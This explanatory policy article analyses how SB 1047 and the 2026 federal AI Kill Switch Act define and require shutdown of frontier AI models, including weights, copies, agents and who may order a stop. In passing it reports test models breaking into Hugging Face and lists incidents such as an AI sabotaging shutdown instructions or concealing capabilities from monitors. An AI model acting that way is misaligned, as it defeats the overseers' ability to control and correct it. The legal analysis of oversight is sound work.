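# Legal and policy definitions of full shutdown for frontier AI models

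## What does it take to shut down a frontier AI model?

The legal term "full shutdown" comes from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a bill better known as SB 1047. The bill defined the term and would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it. Several legislatures have since used other wording to pursue the same aim of ensuring that somebody can stop a frontier AI model (one of the largest and most capable models of its day) if it turns out to be dangerous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still in committee in late November 2026, lists "shut down" among the things a developer must be able to do but does not define it. Both bills mainly target AI whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing.

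A rule requiring the full shutdown of an AI model is harder to write than one for a machine in a single building, because a model is closer to a file, which people can copy.

### Weights, copies and instances

A model consists mostly of its weights: billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers arrive at these numbers through a training run, in which a large cluster of processors works for weeks or months and adjusts the weights a little at a time. The developer saves the weights at intervals along the way, so that a crash costs hours of work and not the whole run. (An interrupted training run therefore leaves something behind, and late in the run that something may already be a capable model.)

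Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. An operator loads the model's weights into processor memory, and software feeds in requests and collects the outputs. Each running process is called an instance, and the stored set of weights it loaded is called a copy. An operator can start thousands of instances from a single copy. After ending every instance, the operator still has the copy, and anyone with the copy, the right software and enough hardware can start new instances.

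People also change their copies by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on additional data, usually to suit it to a particular job. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. A derivative is any copy of a model, whether unmodified, modified or combined with other software. Some derivatives are on the machines of a host, a company that runs the model for the developer or for customers. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download and run. The developer can take the download page offline later, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have.

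### Where someone can stop it

The obvious way to shut down a model is to end every running instance, which stops new output at once. This leaves the stored weights intact and does not stop whatever earlier outputs have set in motion, which can be a lot when the model drives an agent. An agent is a model joined to a program that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. To send an email, for example, the model outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the program and the model ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms. If the model's operator stops the model, the program keeps running, with some instructions already issued. If someone shuts down the program's server instead, the model keeps serving other users. Neither step recalls messages already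 sent or reverses payments already made.

The split also has an advantage, since the program is ordinary software and will stop when someone revokes a password or cuts a connection, whatever the model outputs.

A second option is to cut off user access, for one account or for everybody. In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Cutting off access does not by itself end a training run or any instances the developer runs for its own purposes, and the weights stay where they were.

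A further step is to delete the stored weights or restrict access to them. Deletion is the most lasting measure against a given copy, but it affects only that copy, and an instance that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep running without the file. Deletion also destroys evidence. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an emergency order would have to preserve the weights, so a model could be shut down in the bill's sense and still exist in full.

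The remaining option is to shut down the hardware. A model cannot run without processors or electricity, and cutting off either does not require the model's cooperation. But doing so also stops any other work on the same machines and may corrupt logs that investigators would need, and a copy of the weights can move to other machines. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none in force that provides for a halt at the servers, processors or power supply. Export controls govern who may acquire processors, but not what the owner then runs on them. SB 1047 would have partly filled this gap. A California Assembly committee analysis of a mid-2024 version describes a duty on operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model. Perez also cites proposals for chips that would keep working only while a manufacturer or regulator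 renewed their authorization.

### One model in six places

Suppose a developer has trained a model and is now training it further. Some time later the model exists in six forms at once.

| | Form of the model | Who has hands on the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unfinished training run | The developer, or a company that rents it the computers |
| 2 | A copy on machines the developer owns or rents | The same |
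| 3 | A copy that a cloud company serves under contract | The cloud company |
| 4 | A fine-tuned version that a customer runs on its own machines | The customer |
| 5 | A copy that someone downloaded after a public release | Whoever downloaded it |
| 6 | A stolen copy | The thief, or whoever has it now |

(Copies 4 and 5 need not come from the same arrangement. A customer can receive weights under a private license without the developer ever releasing them to the public.)

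The developer can shut down copies 1 and 2 with its own staff and passwords. For copy 3, much depends on the contract, which may give the developer remote controls or only a right to ask for a shutdown. For copy 4, the developer's means of control is probably legal. It can withdraw the customer's license if the terms allow, which makes further use a breach, but the processors keep running until the customer stops them. Copy 5 may be on one laptop or ten thousand servers, and nobody keeps a list of where it is, while whoever has copy 6 has strong reason to hide it.

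The developer has less control over the copies further down this table, but they may well be no less dangerous, because a person with the weights can use fine-tuning to remove safeguards that the developer trained in. SB 1047's definition of full shutdown covered the copies that a developer controls. That includes those at the top of the table, but exactly where the line falls is open to dispute. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI is on phones, laptops and data-center networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." She was speaking of AI in general, much of which is far from the frontier, but her point applies fully to copies 5 and 6 and hardly at all to copy 2.

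### Five things a shutdown rule has to settle

A shutdown rule has to specify what must stop, what counts as stopped, whose copies it covers, who decides and on what evidence, and what happens afterwards. If it leaves any of these out, whoever has to apply the rule in an emergency will have to decide them.

A shutdown rule could apply to training, inference, user access, or the programs through which an agent acts, among other things. A rule that covered only inference would stop copies 2 to 5, if the people running them complied, but leave copy 1 in training. A rule that covered only training would stop copy 1 and leave the others running.

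A separate question is what counts as stopped, which is easy to overlook because the answer is obvious for most machines. A paused training run can resume from its last saved weights, so it is unclear whether it has stopped, or whether the weights must also be deleted. Stopping a model also affects everything that depends on it. Perez draws a comparison with chemical plants, where operators have to shut down the process in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release they are trying to prevent. A model that helps run a hospital or a power grid might need similar care, and SB 1047 included a requirement that developers consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to halt them "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it doesn't define the term. He argues that what counts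 as a safe state for an agent depends on which part someone stopped and what they preserved.

The six-copy model is most useful for the third element, whose copies the rule includes. A drafter can tie the rule to control, ownership, authorship of the original weights, or the location of the machines, and each choice covers a different set of copies in the table. Once copy 5 exists, a developer could not comply with a rule that makes it answerable for every copy, so such a rule makes sense only if its purpose is to discourage developers from releasing weights at all.

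Someone also has to decide when to stop the model, whether that is the developer, a regulator, a court, or a customer's engineer. Perez divides this decision into three questions: who has the authority to stop a system, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging it. All three were in dispute in the June 2026 case. The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The two sides could agree that a bypass existed and still disagree about whether it justified a stop.

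The last stage of a shutdown is the aftermath, which includes preserving weights and logs, notifying users, checking that the stop took effect, providing a route of appeal, and setting the conditions for restarting. Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on July 1, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. No existing AI law prescribed those steps in advance. None of the instruments Perez surveyed fully specifies when operation may resume.

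*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) raises three doubts about the current proposals: who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off, and when it is justified. The five elements cover these and add how to prove that the model has stopped and how to restore it, two questions that tend to come up late.

### Being able to stop and having to stop

A capability duty is a legal duty to be able to stop a model, and it applies at all times. A duty to stop applies only when something triggers it, which can be a shutdown order or a condition written into the law itself. A shutdown order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop a model or limit its operation.

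Perez gives examples from older technologies of both capability duties and instructions to stop. In 1893 Congress imposed a capability duty when it required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, so that the engineer could control the train's speed. The law did not tell any engineer to stop a train. In March 2019 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration grounded two models of the Boeing 737 by emergency order, which instructed people to stop flying planes they were already able to ground.

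The AI Kill Switch Act puts the capability duty in one subsection and the emergency order in the next. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, likewise calls for AI systems to have kill switches and for the federal government to have clear authority and a process to shut down rogue models. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would issue the order and the company would carry it out, so the bill would not create a single button in a government building, as the nickname might suggest. SB 1047 centered on capability, requiring the developer to be able to enact a full shutdown and to describe beforehand the conditions under which it would do so.

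A duty to be able to shut a model down and a duty to obey shutdown orders can each fail without the other. If the law requires only the capability, the company may decline to use it, perhaps because a shutdown would be very expensive. If the law provides only for orders, an official may order a shutdown that the company has no way to carry out. An order to the developer to shut down copy 6 would have this problem.

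Perez has some evidence on which shortfall is more common. He had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of them, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not occur, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly had some practical means of intervening but no one with clear legal or institutional authority to use it. Cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means. The database probably undercounts successful stops, because a system halted in time may leave nothing to report, so the 80 percent figure deserves some caution. The difference between kinds of harm seems less affected by this undercount, and it suggests that a capability duty matters most for the agents that have lately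 worried legislators.

A shutdown mechanism that exists on paper may also fail in practice. ITPro reports that in a July 2026 survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 percent of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The questions were mostly about companies' own use of agents, not about frontier developers, but drafters who want a shutdown mechanism that works would do well to require testing it too.

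### Dates, 2024 to 2026

LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) track the California bill. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) announces a later state law on frontier models, which gives no one the power to halt a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) covers the federal bill up to late November.

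| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | Introduction of SB 1047 | LegiScan |
| August 28–29, 2024 | Passage by the California Assembly and Senate | California Legislature |
| September 29, 2024 | Veto of SB 1047 | Perez |
| September 29, 2025 | Signing of SB 53 | California Governor's Office |
| July 23, 2026 | Introduction of the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House | Broadband Breakfast |
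| September 15, 2026 | Introduction of the Stop Rogue AI Act | ITPro |
| September 16, 2026 | Failure of an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate | ITPro |
| September 24, 2026 | Introduction of a separate AI Emergency Button Act in the House | ITPro |
| November 26, 2026 | H.R. 9917 still in the House Homeland Security Committee | Broadband Breakfast |

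## What did California's SB 1047 mean by a full shutdown?

The final text of SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model a developer controls, and all covered model derivatives the developer controls. A covered model was one developed with more than certain amounts of computing power and money, and a covered model derivative was roughly a copy of one, altered or not. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wanted to prevent what the bill called critical harms, such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

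The developer would therefore have to stop training as well as cut off customers. It would also have to shut down any instances it runs for its own purposes, since the definition makes no exception for them.

The bill is less clear about how many models a developer with several would have to stop. Early drafts required the capability to shut down "the covered model", meaning the one the developer was about to train. The final version omits those words, and its definition covers "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer" without tying them to any one model. Under a literal reading, a company with one dangerous model might have to stop the copies of its other covered models too. Legislators probably didn't intend that, because a neighboring clause refers to a shutdown of "particular covered model derivatives", which makes sense only if the developer can shut down some derivatives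 and leave others running.

### Which models the bill covered

A newly trained model would have been a covered model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million of computing power, priced at average cloud rates when training began. The developer would have made a reasonable estimate of the cost. From January 1, 2027, a state agency would have set the number of operations by regulation, but it could not have changed the dollar amount, which would have risen only with inflation.

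To be covered, a model had to pass both the computing test and the cost test. The two thresholds coincide when computing costs $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, since 10²⁶ operations then cost $100 million. At any lower price, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs less than $100 million and falls outside the bill, so as computing got cheaper, the cost test would have decided which models the bill covered. In its June 18, 2024 analysis for the California Legislature, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that legislators might one day have to change the dollar figure themselves. The committee also estimated that the most advanced models of the time were at about a tenth of the computing threshold, which would mean the bill covered no existing model.

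A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. The company was then the new model's developer, with its own duty to be able to shut it down. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explainer in defense of the bill, says that someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties.

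The committee doubted that 3 × 10²⁵ operations was the right threshold. Below it, the original developer remained responsible for the risks of other people's fine-tuning, and it was nearly a third of the computing needed to make a covered model in the first place. The analysis cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). By a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A fine-tuner could therefore change a model substantially while using far less computing than the threshold. This was a bigger problem for the bill's general safety duties than for its shutdown duty, which applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

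### Which copies counted as derivatives

The bill listed four kinds of covered model derivative:

- an unmodified copy
- a copy that someone had modified in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, for instance by giving it tools or removing its safeguards
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned, within certain limits
- a copy combined with other software

The bill counted even an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so nearly every set of weights that a developer loads onto a server is one, and derivatives make up most of what a full shutdown would stop. A copy combined with other software was also a derivative, which means the definition could cover agents. When a developer runs both the model and the program that gives it tools, a full shutdown would have to stop both. But if a customer runs the program and it only sends requests to the developer's servers, the developer does not control it,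 and the bill did not require the developer to be able to stop it.

The final version's limits on fine-tuned copies appear to contain a drafting error. In the June version, any copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations was a derivative. The final version adds that the fine-tuning must have cost more than $10 million. The drafters seem to have carried this minimum over from the definition of a covered model, but for derivatives it perversely excludes the less expensive copies. A copy fine-tuned for $12 million could be a derivative of this kind, while one fine-tuned for $50,000 could not. And once computing cost less than about 33 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost less than $10 million, so no fine-tuned copy would qualify.

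This might have mattered in a real shutdown. Developers ordinarily fine-tune their own models before offering them to the public, often for far less than $10 million, so a lawyer could have argued that the public version was not a derivative and could keep running. A court would probably have rejected the argument. It could have treated the public version as the covered model itself, or as a copy combined with other software, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

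### What a developer had to do

SB 1047 required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. The timing matters because a model may already be capable before its training ends. The bill also required developers to reevaluate their capabilities and safeguards every year.

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would manage the model's risks and detailing the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown. The bill let the developer choose these conditions, but required it to ensure that the protocol was "implemented as written" and to make senior staff responsible for this. The developer therefore had to be able to shut down, and also had to do so when its own conditions were met. For example, a company whose protocol promised a shutdown after a theft of the model's weights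 would have broken the law if a theft occurred and it kept operating the model.

A developer could have set conditions for a full shutdown so remote that they would never apply, or revised them when they became inconvenient, so long as it published the changed protocol within 30 days of a material change. Publication would have given outsiders some chance to object, though the developer could have redacted trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger the public. The attorney general could have requested the unredacted text, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance each year. None of these measures required a trial shutdown, so a developer could have formally met the duty with controls that nobody had ever used.

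One rule in the bill applied regardless of the protocol. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, the developer could not use it or make it available, except for training, for reasonable evaluation, or to comply with the law. This required less than a full shutdown because the developer could keep training and testing the model.

When enacting a full shutdown, the developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure by the effects its loss would have in California, so a power failure in another state would not obviously have counted. The bill did not require the developer to warn hospitals or utilities, or to shut the model down gradually. It also did not explain how to weigh a certain disruption against a possible catastrophe, so the developer would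 have had to decide that in an emergency.

Two other provisions bear on a shutdown. A developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including a critical failure of its technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A shutdown that did not work could have been such an incident. And the developer's duties gave way where they strictly conflicted with a federal government contract, so an agency that had contracted for uninterrupted service might have kept a model running. (Operators of large computing clusters had a shutdown duty of their own.)

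### Who could order a shutdown

SB 1047 gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly. The attorney general could sue a developer over a violation, and a court would decide the remedy. The final text let a court impose penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. These penalties applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

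A court could also have granted an injunction, or "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains an injunction as an order to a developer to modify or cease its behavior, so a court could probably have ordered a shutdown by telling the developer to stop running the model. It is less certain that a court could have ordered the developer to delete the weights, because that is a far more drastic step to base on the same general wording.

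Earlier versions of the bill explicitly allowed courts to order a full shutdown. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 draft, lists that order along with "deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model". Both were still in the June analysis by the California Legislature's privacy committee, but neither is in the final text. Wiener had agreed in June to restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which is probably when the two orders were removed.

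The final wording gave the attorney general more power in one respect. Earlier drafts let a court order a shutdown or deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text put no such condition on injunctions, so a court could have acted against a developer that had merely failed to build a shutdown capability, for instance by forbidding it to start training until it had one.

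### How the definition changed between February and August

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, defined a full shutdown much more broadly. It meant stopping a covered model and every copy and derivative of it on any computer or storage device that "a person" possessed, controlled or had in custody, including machines that someone else provided remotely by agreement, such as rented cloud servers.

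"A person" might mean whoever is carrying out the shutdown, in which case the developer had to be able to stop only the copies on its own machines. But the bill defined a person as almost any individual, company or private group. Every copy outside government is in the possession of some such person, so the phrase might equally have required a developer to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the duty as a "kill switch" for all copies and derivatives on all computers and storage devices, without specifying whose, which gave open-source developers some reason to worry.

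Before training a model, a developer had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, the capability to enable catastrophic harm. If the developer could make this determination before training, the shutdown duty never applied. Otherwise, it had to put a full shutdown capability in place before training began and keep it until it could make the determination, perhaps after testing the finished model.

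The California Legislature's April 16 draft kept the definition of full shutdown word for word, but renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and let developers choose whether to seek one. A developer that claimed the exemption by honest mistake still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. This duty to stop had a definite trigger, but it was removed along with the exemption.

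In the June 5 draft, the California Legislature specified whose machines the definition covered by replacing "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models that people accessed under a license that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. That describes a typical open-source license, which anybody may use on the same terms. It also seems to describe the standard terms that subscribers to a commercial chatbot accept, so the exclusion might have removed a large part of a developer's own service from the definition.

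The privacy committee replaced all of this at its June 18 hearing. According to its analysis, the shutdown requirement had caused "constant consternation for the open-source community". The committee wanted a definition that developers could satisfy through the hardware that trains or runs a model, without building anything into the model, and it wanted to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. The new wording removed the references to computers and storage devices and introduced the list of training, covered model and derivatives.

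Listing derivatives separately also helped close a loophole. Earlier drafts exempted derivative models from most of the bill's requirements and counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

At the same hearing, the committee abolished the limited duty exemption. A coalition of industry groups under the California Chamber of Commerce had called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer could not test a model before it existed and, as the coalition read the bill, could not train it before determining that it qualified. The Senate Judiciary Committee had answered in April that developers only had to determine whether they could make that finding, and that most probably could not before training. The privacy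 committee agreed that the timing was confusing, but the chamber had not asked it to abolish the exemption. The committee said it made little sense to exempt some models above the threshold entirely when the bill's premise was that all of them are inherently risky. After June, every developer of a covered model needed the shutdown capability, and the duty never ended.

The California Legislature's bill history lists amendments on June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. During that period, legislators made three further changes to the shutdown provisions. The committee's version defined a full shutdown as the cessation of "any of" the items on its list, so a developer able to stop only training might have complied. The final text requires the cessation of "all of" them. It also applies the phrase "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well as derivatives, rather than to derivatives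 alone, and adds a clause on critical infrastructure.

| Version (2024) | What had to stop | Whose copies | When the developer needed the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 and April 16 | A covered model with all copies and derivatives | Those on computers and storage devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | From before training until a finding of safety |
| June 5 | The same | Those of the original developer or a cluster operator, except under certain standard licenses | From before training until an exemption |
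| June 18 (committee proposal) | Any of: training, a covered model, derivatives | For derivatives, those the developer controls | From before training, with no end |
| August (final) | All of: training, covered models, derivatives | For models and derivatives, those the developer controls | From before training, with no end |

### Deletion, speed and control

"Cessation of operation" most naturally means that the model stops running. A developer could therefore have kept the weights on a disk and still achieved a full shutdown. The drafting history supports this reading. The enforcement provisions of the spring drafts treated deletion and full shutdown as separate orders, which would have been pointless if one included the other. The reference to storage devices, the strongest hint that stored copies mattered, had also been removed by the end of June.

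The definition also sets no minimum duration and no conditions for restarting. A developer could have shut down and resumed the next day, unless its own protocol, a court or the ban on unreasonably risky use prevented it. But the definition has no exception for research. The ban on risky use allowed evaluation, but running a model to find out what went wrong is still operating it, so doing so would, strictly speaking, have ended the full shutdown.

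The bill set no time limit for "promptly", though it set limits elsewhere, such as 72 hours to report an incident and 30 days to publish a changed protocol. There may have been good reason for this. Ending a training run may take minutes, while a model that helps to run a power grid might need an orderly handover, and the clause on critical infrastructure suggests that legislators expected some shutdowns to be slower. The bill required developers to consider industry best practices and federal guidance, which might eventually have supplied a figure. Until then, neither a company nor its auditor could have known whether six hours was prompt enough.

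The hardest word to interpret is "controlled", which the bill did not define. Some of the six forms of a model in the previous section are easy to classify. A developer controls its own training run and the copies on machines it owns, but not a copy that a thief has taken. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that copies other people use after a public release are also outside the developer's control. The unclear cases are the copy that a cloud company serves under contract and the fine-tuned version that a customer runs under a private license. If control means the practical ability to stop a model, the answer depends on who holds the passwords. If a legal right is enough, a developer that can terminate the contract controls the copy even though someone else must switch it off. American courts face a similar question when they decide which documents a party must hand over in a lawsuit,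 and many count documents that the party has a legal right to obtain from others.

The earlier drafts don't settle whether "controlled" covers rented servers. They expressly included machines that someone else provided by agreement, but legislators may have dropped those words because they thought "controlled" already covered such machines, or because they wanted a narrower rule. Legislators also dropped "custody" and "possession", which suggests that merely holding a copy for someone else was no longer enough.

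A narrow reading would have given developers a reason to leave control with somebody else. To guard against one version of this, the bill would have required courts to disregard the corporate structure of affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged that structure to limit liability, and the arrangement would have frustrated penalties or an injunction. That rule would not have covered a contract with an independent cloud company.

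### Objections to the shutdown clause

In its June analysis for the Legislature, the privacy committee quotes the main objection to the clause itself, from the California Chamber of Commerce. The chamber argued that the clause would make it difficult to release models openly, because developers would have to build in shutdown capabilities and might be liable for uses they could neither foresee nor block. It also found the June 5 license exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and in any case insufficient.

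The committee deleted the exclusion and replied that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for models they controlled. It wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that the bill prescribed no method for a full shutdown. The committee's answer to the technical complaint seems right, at least for the final text, because a developer could have met the duty with ordinary control over its own servers and accounts, without adding any special mechanism to released weights.

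Narrowing the shutdown clause did not remove the complaint about liability. Other parts of the final bill still required developers to take reasonable care that derivatives of their models did not pose unreasonable risks, including derivatives they did not control. A company deciding whether to publish its weights would have had to consider what other people might do with them, even though it had no duty to be able to stop those people. The wider dispute over open-weight models was largely about this responsibility.

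The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, rejected the bill's premise, and with it the need for a shutdown capability. It called the threats "imagined" and dismissed talk of "machines run amok". The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that industry leaders and prominent researchers had publicly warned of such dangers, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, who called the risks "very real". Expert warnings are not proof, but a legislature should require a means of stopping a model before one escapes control. The requirement adds little burden for a developer that can already turn off its own servers.

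### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and the computing used to train them, which he argued could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. These objections concern which models the bill covered and do not suggest that Newsom thought a shutdown capability unreasonable for a dangerous model. He said he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

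A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener on frontier models. It is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it does not define full shutdown, require developers to be able to carry one out, or require them to write down when they would do so. A developer that chooses to include shutdown conditions in its framework must follow them.

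## What would the federal kill-switch bills of 2026 require?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. That week, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would make the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for both its capability duty and its emergency orders, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal government's main civilian cybersecurity office.

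The capability duty would not bind companies directly. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary would have to issue a rule within 90 days of enactment, and again every year, requiring each covered company to maintain a technical capability to:

- stop inference of the technology
- terminate user access to it
- suspend access for a particular account, user or "use pattern"
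- shut it down

Unlike terminating user access, stopping inference would also end the company's own instances, because the text makes no exception for internal use.

The power to suspend is narrower, applying to accounts, users and patterns of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky because they might lead to an incident the bill covers, or might break the law or the terms of service. A pattern of use could be a series of requests that resembles preparation for a cyberattack and comes from hundreds of accounts, none of which looks suspicious alone.

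The bill sets no time limit for a stop to take effect and doesn't require a company to test its controls, but the Secretary's rule could add both requirements.

### What "shut down" could add

The bill does not define "shut down". Courts generally try to give each item in a statutory list its own effect, so a judge would look for something a shutdown does that the other three actions do not. That is hard to find because a model that has stopped inference already produces no output for anyone.

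One possibility is training. SB 1047 expressly included training in a full shutdown, while the Kill Switch Act never mentions it. A company could stop inference and go on training the same model, at least by some methods. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own outputs, so it has to run in order to learn, and an order to stop inference would arguably interrupt that kind of training anyway.)

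Shutdown is better read as covering the rest of the system too. The bill defines an "artificial intelligence system" to include software, hardware and tools that operate autonomously by means of AI. If an agent has already queued a hundred payments, stopping inference prevents it from adding more, but the program that holds the payment account will still send the hundred. Shutting down the system would mean stopping that program as well, at least where the company runs it. This reading follows from the bill's definition and would let an official order a halt to actions that continue after inference stops.

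A shutdown might also be meant to last longer than a suspension. Elsewhere the bill lists "suspending" and "shutting down" as separate measures, which suggests a company can expect to resume after a suspension but perhaps not after a shutdown. A shutdown is unlikely to mean deleting the weights, because a company under an emergency order would have to preserve them.

The Secretary's rule could spell out what a shutdown involves. But the bill expressly tells the Secretary to update only two definitions, "covered entity" and "covered technology", and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. CISA would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down covered technology, due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the rule. A company might therefore need a shutdown capability before CISA had published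 its standards.

### Milder measures

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring what the bill calls a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Under this framework, a company with evidence of a credible risk of an incident would choose from a range of responses according to how severe and immediate the risk is. The company could slow the model down, limit user access, reduce its computing power, disable a single capability, suspend the model or shut it down. It could also move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. For example, a company that caught its model probing outside networks might remove its web access but let it keep answering questions, while a hospital that relied on the model switched to last year's version.

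The bill requires the Secretary only to consider these measures, though accounts of it tend to present them as requirements. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, lists throttling among the abilities that developers would have to maintain, and Anadolu adds reducing computing power and disabling individual capabilities. The Secretary could consider the framework, reject it and still comply with the law. Companies would then need only the four basic capabilities, which are blunt except for the one that targets particular accounts and patterns. The bill likewise requires the Secretary only to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rule.

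### Which models and companies the Act covers

An AI system is a covered technology if a company developed it with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing U.S. price of cloud computing. Unlike SB 1047, the bill has no second threshold of 10²⁶ operations and doesn't fix the date of the price. Suppose a company uses $150 million of computing to develop a model in 2026, and cloud prices halve by 2029. The same computing would then cost $75 million, and the law might no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as capable. The Secretary determines the price and could prevent this by using the price that applied during development.

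To be covered, an entity must operate the technology or a system that incorporates it, make the technology available to third parties (for instance through a hosted service), and have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

These conditions probably exclude some of the models that most need an off switch. Suppose a start-up spends $300 million on computing, releases its first model in February 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December. It had no revenue from the model in 2026, so it would not be a covered entity in 2027. The duty would first apply in January 2028, eleven months after the release. If the start-up instead kept the model for its own staff, it would have neither outside users nor revenue, and the duty would never apply.

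The outcome is less clear for an established company. Suppose it earns $3 billion a year from one model and trains a stronger one that only its own researchers use. The revenue condition refers to revenue from "such technology". If a court applied this to each model separately, the stronger model would fall outside the law. But the capability duty concerns "a covered technology of such covered entity". This could mean that the older model makes the company a covered entity, and that the duty then covers every model it runs above the $100 million mark. The broader reading fits the bill's purpose better, because developers replace their models so often that a model-by-model test would regularly miss the newest one.

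The Secretary could close some of these gaps. The same 90-day deadline applies to the first update of the two definitions, and one factor in that update is the need to cover entities whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. That could justify a rule covering a start-up with no revenue. But a company's lawyers would certainly question whether an agency may "update" a $500 million threshold to zero, and a less interested Secretary could use the same power to narrow the law. The Secretary could not remove the exemption for entities that operate or make available a covered technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

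### What counts as an incident

An emergency order depends on a covered incident, and there are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
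- a "loss-of-control scenario"

(Occurrences during structured testing don't count.)

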